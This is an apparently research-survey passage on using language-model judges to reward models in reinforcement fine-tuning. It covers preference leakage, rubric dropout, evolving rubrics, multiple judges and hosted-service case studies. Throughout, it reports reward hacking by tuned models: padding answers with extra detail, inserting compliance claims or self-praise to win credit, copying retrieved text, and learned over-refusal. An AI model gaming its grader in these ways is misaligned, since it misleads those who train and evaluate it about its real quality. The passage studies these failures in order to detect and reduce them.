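Preference leakage begins before reinforcement learning, when a model learns from another model's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers to create its "students". They used versions without instruction training so the students would not already have learned another model's style. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two general tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

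The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For teachers $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when its own teacher judges, and $\bar W_i$ is the average of that share and the share it wins when the other teacher judges. If each teacher gives its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other student 40 per cent, both averages are 50 per cent and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 per cent. Both teachers judge the same answers, so differences in the students' quality can't produce the score, but the score doesn't show which teacher judges more accurately.

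For the Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Neither pair of students taught by GPT-4o and Llama showed much leakage, perhaps because the two teachers have similar preferences despite coming from different developers.

Li, Sun and colleagues then took the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote those answers.

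| Relation between the writer and the judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same developer but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

Leakage weakens quickly as the relation becomes more distant. The last row may exaggerate this decline because the older judges were also weaker. Inconsistent verdicts would push both students' shares towards 50 per cent and hide a preference.

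Much of the effect came from surface features. In runs with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini then fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, while the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent. A judge can favour a related style without recognising its source. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier identified the right student out of three 82.4 per cent of the time.

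Li, Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a model related to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Extra instructions in the prompt made no useful difference, but calibration on held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. An unrelated judge might have made some of the same errors, for example if the related models wrote longer answers than people wanted.

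In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the tuned model learns from the judge's scores rather than its text. The closest condition in the study was direct preference optimisation, in which a student model learns from a judge's choices between pairs of answers. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent in this condition and 23.6 per cent with supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own answers. Hundreds of RFT steps might pass on more of the judge's preferences than this single round of preference optimisation did.

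The risk is clearer for a company that runs supervised fine-tuning first. If GPT-4o writes the refund company's example replies and later scores the tuned model, the score could be too high from the start. If every reply in a GRPO group has the same style inherited from GPT-4o, the extra credit cancels out within the group, but it still misleads a company comparing this model with one trained on its support managers' letters.

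### Training against a copy of the same model

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, offer some of the most direct evidence on whether gains measured by a judge from the model's own family hold up under other judges. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Language models extracted research goals from published papers, along with a ten-item rubric for each goal. For each item, the judge also checked the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific and cost-efficient. The plan earned credit for an item only if the judge found no violation.

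The judge could see the rubric and a reference solution, which the tuned model could not. The researchers had found that models small enough for them to run themselves were too lenient, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. Plans over 750 words received a penalty.

The Qwen judge's scores rose throughout training on machine-learning goals. After about step 120, they began to diverge from those of Claude 4 Sonnet, which applied the same rubrics to plans for held-out goals. The Qwen judge's ratings of the plans' cost-efficiency rose while Claude's fell. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have fooled the judge. They therefore kept the checkpoint from step 100.

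The table gives the percentage of rubric items that three outside judges credited before and after training, for models trained separately in each field.

| Field | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 23.2 → 30.2 | 35.6 → 40.9 | 18.1 → 23.2 |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 24.1 → 27.9 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 20.4 → 23.8 |
| Medicine | 38.8 → 43.5 | 50.6 → 54.4 | 29.3 → 37.0 |

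With the rubrics, every outside judge found an improvement in every field. Claude's figures are the least independent, because the researchers used its scores to decide when to stop tuning. Without the rubrics, GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the tuned model's plans in all three fields, but Claude preferred them in only 51.8 per cent of comparisons in machine learning and fewer than 30 per cent in the other two.

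Human experts supported the machine-learning result. Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 goals, three per goal, and preferred the tuned model's plan 70 per cent of the time. Its average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. But they chose its plans as more feasible only 36.4 per cent of the time, which fits Claude's criticism about cost. Training against a copy of itself therefore improved the model for at least 100 steps, but apparently made its plans less feasible, a quality the copy judged poorly.

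A judge from an unrelated family can also lead to divergence, as GPT-4o-mini did in Scale AI's medical runs, so the divergence after step 120 does not show that the shared family is the cause.

Goel and colleagues also trained smaller models from three families against the same Qwen3-30B judge. The table shows the average credit the three outside judges gave on machine-learning goals.

| Tuned model | Same family as the judge? | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
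|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 17.1 | 28.3 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 12.0 | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 4.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |

If the Qwen judge missed more faults in Qwen models than in other models, Qwen3-4B should have gained less than the others by outside standards, but its gain fell between theirs. This is weak evidence against a family effect, because the models started from very different levels and the Gemma run stopped at step 100 instead of 200. A better comparison would use the gap between the Qwen judge's score and the outside judges' scores in each run, since that gap measures undeserved credit.

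Llama and Gemma were not paired with judges from their own families because the small Llama and Gemma models were poor, lenient judges in early tests. Here, a judge from another family was also the better judge, and the same may often be true for customers who can choose freely.

### A Qwen judge that credited too much

One comparison seems to point strongly to a family effect. When Mahmoud and colleagues checked candidate judges against their reference panel, Qwen3-30B wrongly credited 37.1 per cent of all medical criteria on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, about seven times GPT-OSS-20B's 5.0 per cent.

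The Qwen judge was also very lenient. It wrongly denied credit on only 1.0 per cent of the criteria, against 4.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. If about a quarter of the criteria deserved credit, the Qwen judge passed roughly half of the rest. Such a lenient judge would probably give undeserved credit to any developer's model. Goel and colleagues made a version of the same judge stricter just by having it list weaknesses first, so the 37.1 per cent may partly reflect the prompt.

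Ability matters within a single family too. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of the medical criteria and GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.4 per cent, though both come from OpenAI. The Qwen judge is the only one of the five main candidates from its family, so its figures cannot separate the effect of being a Qwen model from that of being a poor judge. It is also a generation newer than the model it graded, and Li, Sun and colleagues found that leakage was weak across generations.

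The panel could also favour GPT-OSS-20B, because one of its three members, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI too. If the two models make the same mistakes, some of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong verdicts would look correct. But GPT-5.4 can decide a majority only when Gemini and Claude disagree, and the panel members agreed on nearly all criteria. This bias could therefore account for only a few of the 32 percentage points.

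A simple check would be to have the same judges grade answers from a Llama model. If Qwen3-30B still wrongly credited about 37 per cent of the criteria, its general leniency would explain that rate. If the rate fell to 15 per cent on equally good Llama answers, that would suggest the shared model family was responsible.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

That check would show whether a family effect exists on fixed answers, but not whether training exploits it. To test that, researchers would need two judges from different families that are equally accurate and equally lenient on answers from a third family. They would then train a model from each of the two judges' families against each judge, with the same rubric, prompts and judge instructions. Human experts, or a panel of models from neither family, would measure how much undeserved credit each run gained.

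Suppose the four combinations produced these increases in undeserved credit, in percentage points:

| Tuned model | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| From family A | 30 | 22 |
| From family B | 24 | 28 |

Looking only at the first row, one might put the family effect at 8 points. But judge A also gave slightly more undeserved credit overall, an average of 27 points against 25. The family effect is the average of the same-family runs minus the average of the others:

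$$F=\frac{30+28}{2}-\frac{22+24}{2}=6$$

This cancels any constant difference between the two judges or the two tuned models. The judges still need to be closely matched, because a tuned model may gain so little from tricking a very lenient judge that any effect of model family would be hidden. With three random seeds for each combination, the experiment would take 12 training runs.

A second version could have an unrelated model rewrite every answer in a neutral style before the judge reads it. If $F$ fell to zero, the likely cause would be self-preference or an inherited style, and a customer could remove the effect by rewriting answers in the same way. If $F$ stayed at 6, shared blind spots would be more likely, and the customer would need code checks or a judge from another developer.

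## Does changing the criteria during training help?

A company that can't choose a judge from another developer may still be able to change the criteria the judge applies. In most of the runs described so far, each prompt kept the same rubric throughout training. If the judge passes any reply with headings as "clearly organised", the model can get that credit at every step by adding headings. Changing the criteria during training might reduce the reward from such a narrow shortcut. Researchers have tried leaving out criteria at random and writing new ones as the model's answers change, whereas rubric repair happens once, before training. Some have also tried using several judges at once.

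### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, published by a team at Scale AI in August 2026, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO. The medical and science prompts came from RubricHub. Many of RubricHub's criteria, such as "well-organized", are general and recur across prompts.

GPT-4o-mini judged the models during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the models on two outside tests. The medical models answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, and the science models answered 368 ResearchQA questions left out of the training data. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent.

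Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, but keeps at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same subset for all 16 answers to a prompt, because GRPO could not sensibly compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls. The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

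| Test | Model size | No dropout (%) | 30% dropped (%) | 50% dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The 3-point gain disappeared in a second run with the same settings, which scored 23.1, just below the run without dropout. Every other figure in the table comes from a single run, so the smaller HealthBench gains could also be due to chance. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because they are mostly larger and appear in all six comparisons.

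The researchers recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. The largest medical model scored 28.7 with 20 per cent dropped, 29.2 with 30, 28.5 with 40, 30.1 with 50 and 27.7 with 60. The score may have fallen at 60 per cent because too few criteria remained to represent a good answer. Each score comes from a single run and the differences are small, so the recommended range is only a sensible starting point.

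Dropout barely changed the medical models' best scores and mainly slowed the decline that followed. On ResearchQA, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A company that could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but it can't find the peak from the training judge's score.

### One step with six criteria

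Suppose the refund company has six equally weighted criteria:

1. The reply states the refund amount.
2. It says when the money will arrive.
3. It apologises.
4. It says whether to return the item.
5. It is clearly organised.
6. It uses plain language.

The judge passes a reply on criterion 5 if it has headings and fails it otherwise. The table shows four replies to one request, with each score followed by its GRPO advantage.

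| Reply | Criteria passed | All six count | Only 1, 2 and 4 count | Only 1, 5 and 6 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, no headings | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.83 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+1.34) | 0.67 (−0.58) |
| B: headings, but no date or return advice | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 0.67 (0) | 0.33 (−0.45) | 1.00 (+1.73) |
| C: no headings or return advice | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 (0) | 0.67 (+0.45) | 0.67 (−0.58) |
| D: headings, but no amount, date or return advice | 3, 5, 6 | 0.50 (−1.41) | 0.00 (−1.34) | 0.67 (−0.58) |

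Under the full rubric, reply B's headings make up for its missing date, so it ties with reply C. If the training step happens to keep criteria 1, 2 and 4, B gets no credit for its headings and C scores higher. If it keeps 1, 5 and 6, training favours B and discourages A, the only complete reply.

There are 20 ways to keep three criteria out of six. B beats C in six of them, loses in six and ties in eight, so dropout does not favour the date over the headings on average. *Rubric Dropout* proves a general version of this. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies an answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and changes nothing else. What it adds is noise, with variance

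$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. (The formula treats each criterion as dropped independently.)

Squaring the weights penalises dependence on a single criterion. Suppose one reply gets its lead over its group from one criterion with a weight of 3, and another gets the same lead from three criteria with a weight of 1 each. If $\delta_k$ is the same for every criterion, the sums are proportional to 9 and 3, so the first reply's advantage has three times the variance. Noisy updates should slow the learning of a narrow shortcut more than that of a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

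### What dropout leaves in place

Dropping some criteria at a training step doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. If a judge treats the sentence "this reply meets every requirement" as true, that sentence can raise its verdict on all six criteria, so it will still raise the score when only three count. The same applies if a judge accepts a bare opening phrase as a full answer.

Dropping half the criteria during training left most of the undeserved credit in place. For the largest medical model, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent. In science, the share fell from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent. These figures don't separate claims of compliance from the judge's other mistakes.

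Near-duplicate criteria are another weakness. If two criteria both reward headings, dropping each with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout, the second method in *Rubric Dropout*, groups criteria with similar wording in advance and drops each group as a unit, so it would remove both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons across model sizes and subjects. The 2.8 comes from the medium-sized medical model, for which the researchers had two runs of each method. They compared the later pair, in which block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against 25.1.

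Dropout also can't make up for a missing criterion, such as one against unapproved vouchers. It would leave the refund company's earlier three-criterion rubric unchanged, because the method always keeps at least three criteria. With a longer rubric, some training steps would drop the criterion for the refund amount, and wrong amounts would go unpenalized in those steps. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but didn't test this.

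### Writing new criteria as the model changes

A fixed rubric can also stop distinguishing between answers. *DRACO* (2026) trained models on long, multi-step tasks, and the reward under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s within about 25 training steps and stayed there. A model trained with GRPO learns little once nearly every answer passes nearly every criterion.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added criteria during training to fill gaps in human-written rubrics. At each step, they paired answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria, typically about eight per prompt after duplicates were removed. Some of these criteria discouraged padding, such as "The response avoids over-specification and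 over-enumeration."

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The new criteria raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4 per cent with the human rubrics alone to 54.0 or 55.0, depending on which earlier version of the model supplied the comparison answers. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0 per cent to between 30.4 and 31.5. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 36.2 per cent to at most 38.1.

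A proof in the same paper explains why missing criteria matter:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le C\,\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ is the training update that a complete list of criteria would produce, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the update from the written rubric, $w_{\text{missing}}$ holds the weights of the criteria left out, and $C$ depends on the model. Adding the right criteria lowers the limit on the error. But the proof assumes the judge's verdict on each criterion is correct, so it doesn't apply when the judge accepts false claims.

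Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. They began with criteria based on a web search for each question. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read all the answers to a question and wrote new criteria, some rewarding useful information the model had found and others penalising bad behaviour. For example, a negative criterion could penalise a model for copying retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate.

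To keep the list short, they deleted any criterion on which every answer got the same score and kept those whose scores varied most. This removes criteria that give GRPO no signal, but it could also remove a ban on copying once no answer copies. Copying might then return until GPT-4.1 detected it again.

Removing the evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. That is a modest part of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the final model's average from 53.9 to 65.6. The 2 points measure report quality, so they don't show how much copying the negative criteria prevented.

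*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, went further and trained the model that writes the criteria. For each set of sampled answers, this model writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. Part of its own reward depends on how well they divide the set:

$$R_{\text{disc}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

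where $\bar v_m$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $m$. A criterion met by four answers out of eight contributes 0.25 before weighting, and one met by all eight contributes 0. But "offers a voucher" and "does not offer a voucher" divide the refund replies equally well, and only the second is right. The rubric writer therefore gets a second reward when its criteria put a separate set of ranked answers in the correct order.

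With this method, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5 per cent before training to 67.1, compared with 58.5 for fixed rubrics written by a much larger Qwen model. The smaller rubric writer had also learned from ranked answers, so the advantage isn't purely due to changing the criteria. A follow-up test measured the effect of changing them more directly by continuing training from the same tuned model with either the previous rubric writer or an updated one. The updated one brought larger gains on all four writing tests. WeChat Search has since deployed a model trained this way, and the paper reports significant gains in use but withholds the figures.

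*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of new criteria most cleanly. When it revised a shared rubric for video scripts, it trained two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with the new. After 20 steps, the copy trained with the new rubric wrote better scripts for all three types of video tested.

In all these methods, a language model still decides whether each answer meets the new criteria. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that research on changing rubrics has generally not changed the scoring procedure. A new criterion that penalises self-praise, for example, works only if the judge can recognise self-praise.

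### Do several judges make different mistakes?

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly passes a bad refund reply 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges passes it 10.4 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five passes it 5.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20 per cent no matter how many judges vote.

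*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged scores from four small models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, the average score kept rising while accuracy fell.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", using judges without an answer key. To discourage guessing, they had each judge accept only the answers it was most confident about. The judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One model trained this way refused to name 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known.

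A majority vote of five judges hardly helped, and the two models still refused 85 and 95 per cent. Four of the judges came from different developers. When one of these four rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

In these cases, judges wrongly refused credit. They may agree less often when giving undeserved credit. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so a second judge would have caught some of them. Shared preferences about form are more worrying. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the habit of writing them spread to new questions in all eight runs. Adding judges won't stop this if they all prefer longer answers, as all five of Soumik's judges did under his most detailed prompt.

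No published run seems to have rotated judges from step to step, but under GRPO's arithmetic, rotation could work better than averaging against a trick that fools only one judge. Suppose a closing line adds 0.10 to one judge's score and nothing to three others'. Averaging cuts the bonus to 0.025, but if the replies otherwise tie, GRPO scales it back up to full strength at every step. With rotation, the line has an advantage only when the susceptible judge is scoring, about a quarter of the time. Every reply in a group would need the same judge, for the same reason that dropout uses one subset per group. Neither approach would reduce the advantage of a line that fools all four judges.

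### The costs of a moving target

Unlike dropout, which adds almost no computation, writing new criteria requires extra model calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) compares methods that each sample 32 answers per step. A fixed rubric needs 32 calls to an outside model, its version of Rezaei and colleagues' method needs 40, and its own method needs about 80. The figure of 40 assumes one extra call per prompt, but Rezaei and colleagues extracted criteria separately from eight pairs per prompt, which would take more calls. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* acknowledges that calls that must wait for one another also slow the run.

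Changing the criteria also makes the training signal less steady. In the six-criterion example, one subset of the criteria gave the only complete reply a negative advantage. *AMARIS* (2026) includes a warning in its rubric-revision prompt that drastic changes can destabilise a model that is learning well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates its rubric writer according to how informative the current reward is, which should avoid needless revisions.

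Finally, scores from different steps are no longer comparable. In *DRACO*, the average reward was about 95 per cent with fixed rubrics and 67 to 74 per cent with changing ones, because the changing criteria were designed so that some answers would fail them. Answers from the main changing-rubric run scored 91.3 per cent when rescored on the fixed rubrics. A company could likewise rescore saved checkpoints on one fixed rubric, but if it used the training judge, the scores would contain the same biases as before.

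### What a hosted grader could do

The refund company could approximate dropout in OpenAI's or Microsoft's format, which lets the judge's prompt include fields from the data file. It could list each request four times, with a different random half of the criteria in each copy, and make one pass through the data instead of four. Each copy would form its own group, so all the replies in a group would be scored on the same criteria. The validation file would keep the full list. This seems to be untested.

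Criteria that depend on the whole group of replies are harder to add, because the grader's placeholders give it only one sampled reply at a time. The company could instead run a short job, compare the new replies with the old ones and revise the rubric before the next job. The next job would continue the same training only if the service let it start from the tuned model.

OpenAI's multigrader can average scores from several judges, but only if they are all OpenAI models. A function on Bedrock could average scores from different developers' judges, or assign each request to one judge. If requests were split evenly between two judges, a phrase that wrongly raises only one judge's scores would increase the reward on about half the requests.

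## What has been observed on the hosted services themselves?

Most of the training runs described so far used open-weight models that researchers trained themselves. There is little public evidence from hosted jobs that use a judge, and most of it comes from companies selling the service, which have little reason to publish failures. OpenAI warns in its grader guide that models in training "sometimes learn to exploit weaknesses in model graders", but doesn't estimate how often. It also promises tools to make this easier to detect during training, but it is now retiring its graders along with the fine-tuning service.

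### A medical job on o4-mini

OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), from the service's early days, describes a hosted model exploiting its judge. The tuned model, o4-mini, read short patient descriptions and had to name the most likely outcome in exactly one phrase. OpenAI took 100 cases for training and 100 for testing from a public set of medical questions with reference answers.

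OpenAI first graded the answers with code that compared their wording with the reference. This grader gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 because the reference was "gall stone ileus", and the reward stayed flat during training. OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a rubric that added up points to a maximum of 1:

| Feature of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | +0.15 |
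| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

The model soon began to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model specified a chewable 325 mg dose and added nitroglycerin. Scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points without any improvement in clinical accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report how many answers were padded or when the padding began.

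The judge had little basis for penalizing the padding. Its prompt contained only the reference and the model's answer, not the instruction to reply with one phrase, and no rule deducted points for extra text. Read literally, the rubric even favours padding, since an exact answer earns 0.15 for the match and 0.15 for the shared words, while adding a synonym and a related disease could bring the total to 1.0. GPT-4.1 may have scored exact answers more generously than that, but the rubric seems to be the main problem.

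OpenAI attributes the higher scores to similarity in wording. Rewarding shared words has caused worse problems in research runs. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using rewards based on word overlap. The models learned to copy passages, and their average accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 0.51 to 0.21. A format penalty, a common defence against this kind of exploit, made the copying worse.

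### Did the revised grader work?

OpenAI rewrote the rubric with the help of o3, a stronger model, using some of the padded answers as examples. In the new version, the judge assigns each answer to one of six levels instead of adding up points, so listing alternatives no longer earns extra credit. For the top five levels, the score is

$$\text{score}=0.9\,c+0.1\,\ell-p$$

where $c$ is the value of the level (1.00 for the same concept, 0.45 for the wrong subtype of the right disease), $\ell$ is the similarity in wording, and $p$ is a deduction of 0.05 if the answer omits a critical word such as "acute". An unrelated answer scores 0.

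One of the rubric's seven worked examples contradicts this formula. It gives the answer "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", with no deduction for the missing "acute". With the deduction, the score would be 0.793. GPT-4.1 therefore could not follow both the rule and the example.

The table shows OpenAI's results on the 100 test cases, with GPT-4.1 scoring the answers by the revised rubric. The averages are calculated from its three runs.

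| Model | Scores in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, before training | 0.675, 0.676, 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini, after training | 0.721, 0.713, 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o3, not tuned | 0.649, 0.672, 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain of about 5 points is modest, given that o3's score varied by more than 6 points between runs. The gain was also measured with the same judge and rubric used in training. The tuned model averaged 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 424 before training, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

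The tuned model still padded some answers after the revision. For one patient, the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever", and the model added the infection that caused it and the type of immune reaction. When wording counts for only a tenth of the score, such additions lower the score only slightly, unless the judge also assigns a lower level.

OpenAI also published a distribution of individual scores, which it interprets as a sign of stronger medical reasoning. However, its example scores fit the formula of the abandoned string grader, and several have more decimal places than the judge's instructions allow. If the whole distribution comes from that grader, it measures wording, not medical reasoning. Whichever grader produced the scores, they aren't encouraging, since the tuned model had 39 answers in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 before training.

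No doctor checked the answers. OpenAI used o3 to check the judge's grading, though it advised that review by experts in the field is essential. OpenAI also suspected that some of the reference answers were wrong, because o3 and the tuned model sometimes scored zero on the same cases.

### Contract review on Nova

AWS's April post on judges, which recommends pass/fail scoring, describes a tuning job for a partner in the legal industry. The tuned model, Nova 2 Lite, read a contract alongside guidelines and earlier contracts, then wrote comments on its risks and recommended actions. The training data were contracts annotated by legal experts. AWS calls the dataset relatively small but doesn't give its size.

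GPT-OSS-120B scored each comment from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether it identified a real problem in the quoted clause, whether the guidelines supported it, and whether the recommended action was clear. After training, Nova scored 4.33 out of 5, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every output had the required format, and the supervised version of Nova also had a perfect format score.

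The 4.33 is based on only the best comment each model wrote for each contract. Suppose a model writes three comments that score 5, 2 and 2. The test records a 5, although the average is 3 and a lawyer would have to read all three. Using only the highest score also tends to favor comments that the judge has overrated. AWS describes the result as an upper bound on performance.

AWS reports no human check of these gains, even though legal experts had annotated the contracts. It also scored the tuned model with a modified judge prompt and found that performance "remained strong", but it gives no figures. AWS takes this as evidence that the model learned general quality rather than what one judge rewards. The test is weak because rewording the prompt may not change the judge's biases. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an article on Amazon's research site, recommends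 giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge, in runs of similar length. Their medical model still scored well on HealthBench, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The same could happen in contract review, since its rubric doesn't cover risks that the model fails to mention.

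### Other hosted jobs

Fireworks AI's *Using Model-as-a-Judge for Reward in Reinforcement Fine Tuning* reports a much larger gain. The company, which sells its own tuning service, trained Qwen2.5 32B on creative writing with a stronger language model as the judge. The tuned model beat the original in 93.8 per cent of comparisons on writing tasks from Arena-Hard. A language model also judged these comparisons, and CHERRL's self-praising model did well on Arena-Hard too.

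When AWS announced its Bedrock service, it claimed average accuracy gains of 66 per cent over base models. Customers can grade with code as well as with a judge, so this average doesn't show how jobs graded by a judge performed.

Hosted jobs can also go wrong without exploitation. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes a real run in which the highest-weighted reward component contributed nothing to learning. That could happen to the refund company if every reply in each group got the same score for stating the amount. The total reward could still rise as the model improved on the apology, so the company would need to track each component separately.

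### How long do hosted jobs train?

Where researchers recorded when exploitation began, it usually began after dozens or hundreds of training steps (step 68 at the earliest in CHERRL). Many hosted jobs may end sooner. For example, Snowflake's tutorial *Tinker RL Fine-Tuning on GSM8K Math* trains a model on the hosted service Tinker for only 10 steps.

| Hosted job or advice | Prompts | Length of training | Answers per prompt |
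|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's medical tutorial | 100 | 5 passes through the data | Not given |
| AWS's contract review | Not given | Up to 516 steps | 8 |
| AWS's advice for a first Nova job | 100–200 | Not given | 4 in its sample configuration |
| Snowflake's mathematics tutorial | 100 per step | 10 steps | 4 |

OpenAI's tutorial doesn't give the number of prompts per step. Five passes through 100 prompts would take about 16 steps with 32 prompts per step, or about 63 with 8. Either way, the job would have ended before the earliest onset in CHERRL. But o4-mini learned to pad its answers in an earlier job that was probably about the same size, so a short job isn't necessarily safe.

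Counting sampled answers may give a better comparison than counting steps. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model had written 15,360 answers by step 60, when the first trick became established. OpenAI would have had to sample about 31 answers per prompt on each of its five passes through 100 prompts to reach that total. It probably sampled fewer, in which case o4-mini learned its shortcut after fewer answers.

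One likely reason is that chatbots already tend to pad their answers. By contrast, before Lyu and colleagues taught their model any tricks, only about one in 9,200 of its answers was the kind of empty answer they were studying. At that rate, a job that samples 2,000 answers would probably produce none, while AWS's contract job, with at least 33,000 answers if it ran to its limit, would produce three or four. A short job should therefore protect better against unusual tricks than against common habits such as extra detail or a confident closing line, so the refund company has more reason to worry about those habits.

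### Do the research findings carry over?

Hosted jobs differ from the research runs in other ways too, and some of the differences should make exploitation more likely.

| Condition in many hosted jobs | Likely effect on exploitation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training steps | Less, especially of rare tricks | Well supported, but OpenAI's case shows the limits |
| A stronger tuned model | Could go either way | Mostly a guess |
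| A small set of prompts | Unclear | A guess |
| One rubric for every prompt | More | Reasoning that fits OpenAI's case, with no direct test |
| Stopping when the judge's score levels off | Little reduction if exploitation has already begun | Research runs in which the score rose during hacking |
| Access to the sampled answers | The same, but easier to catch | Detection tests in CHERRL |

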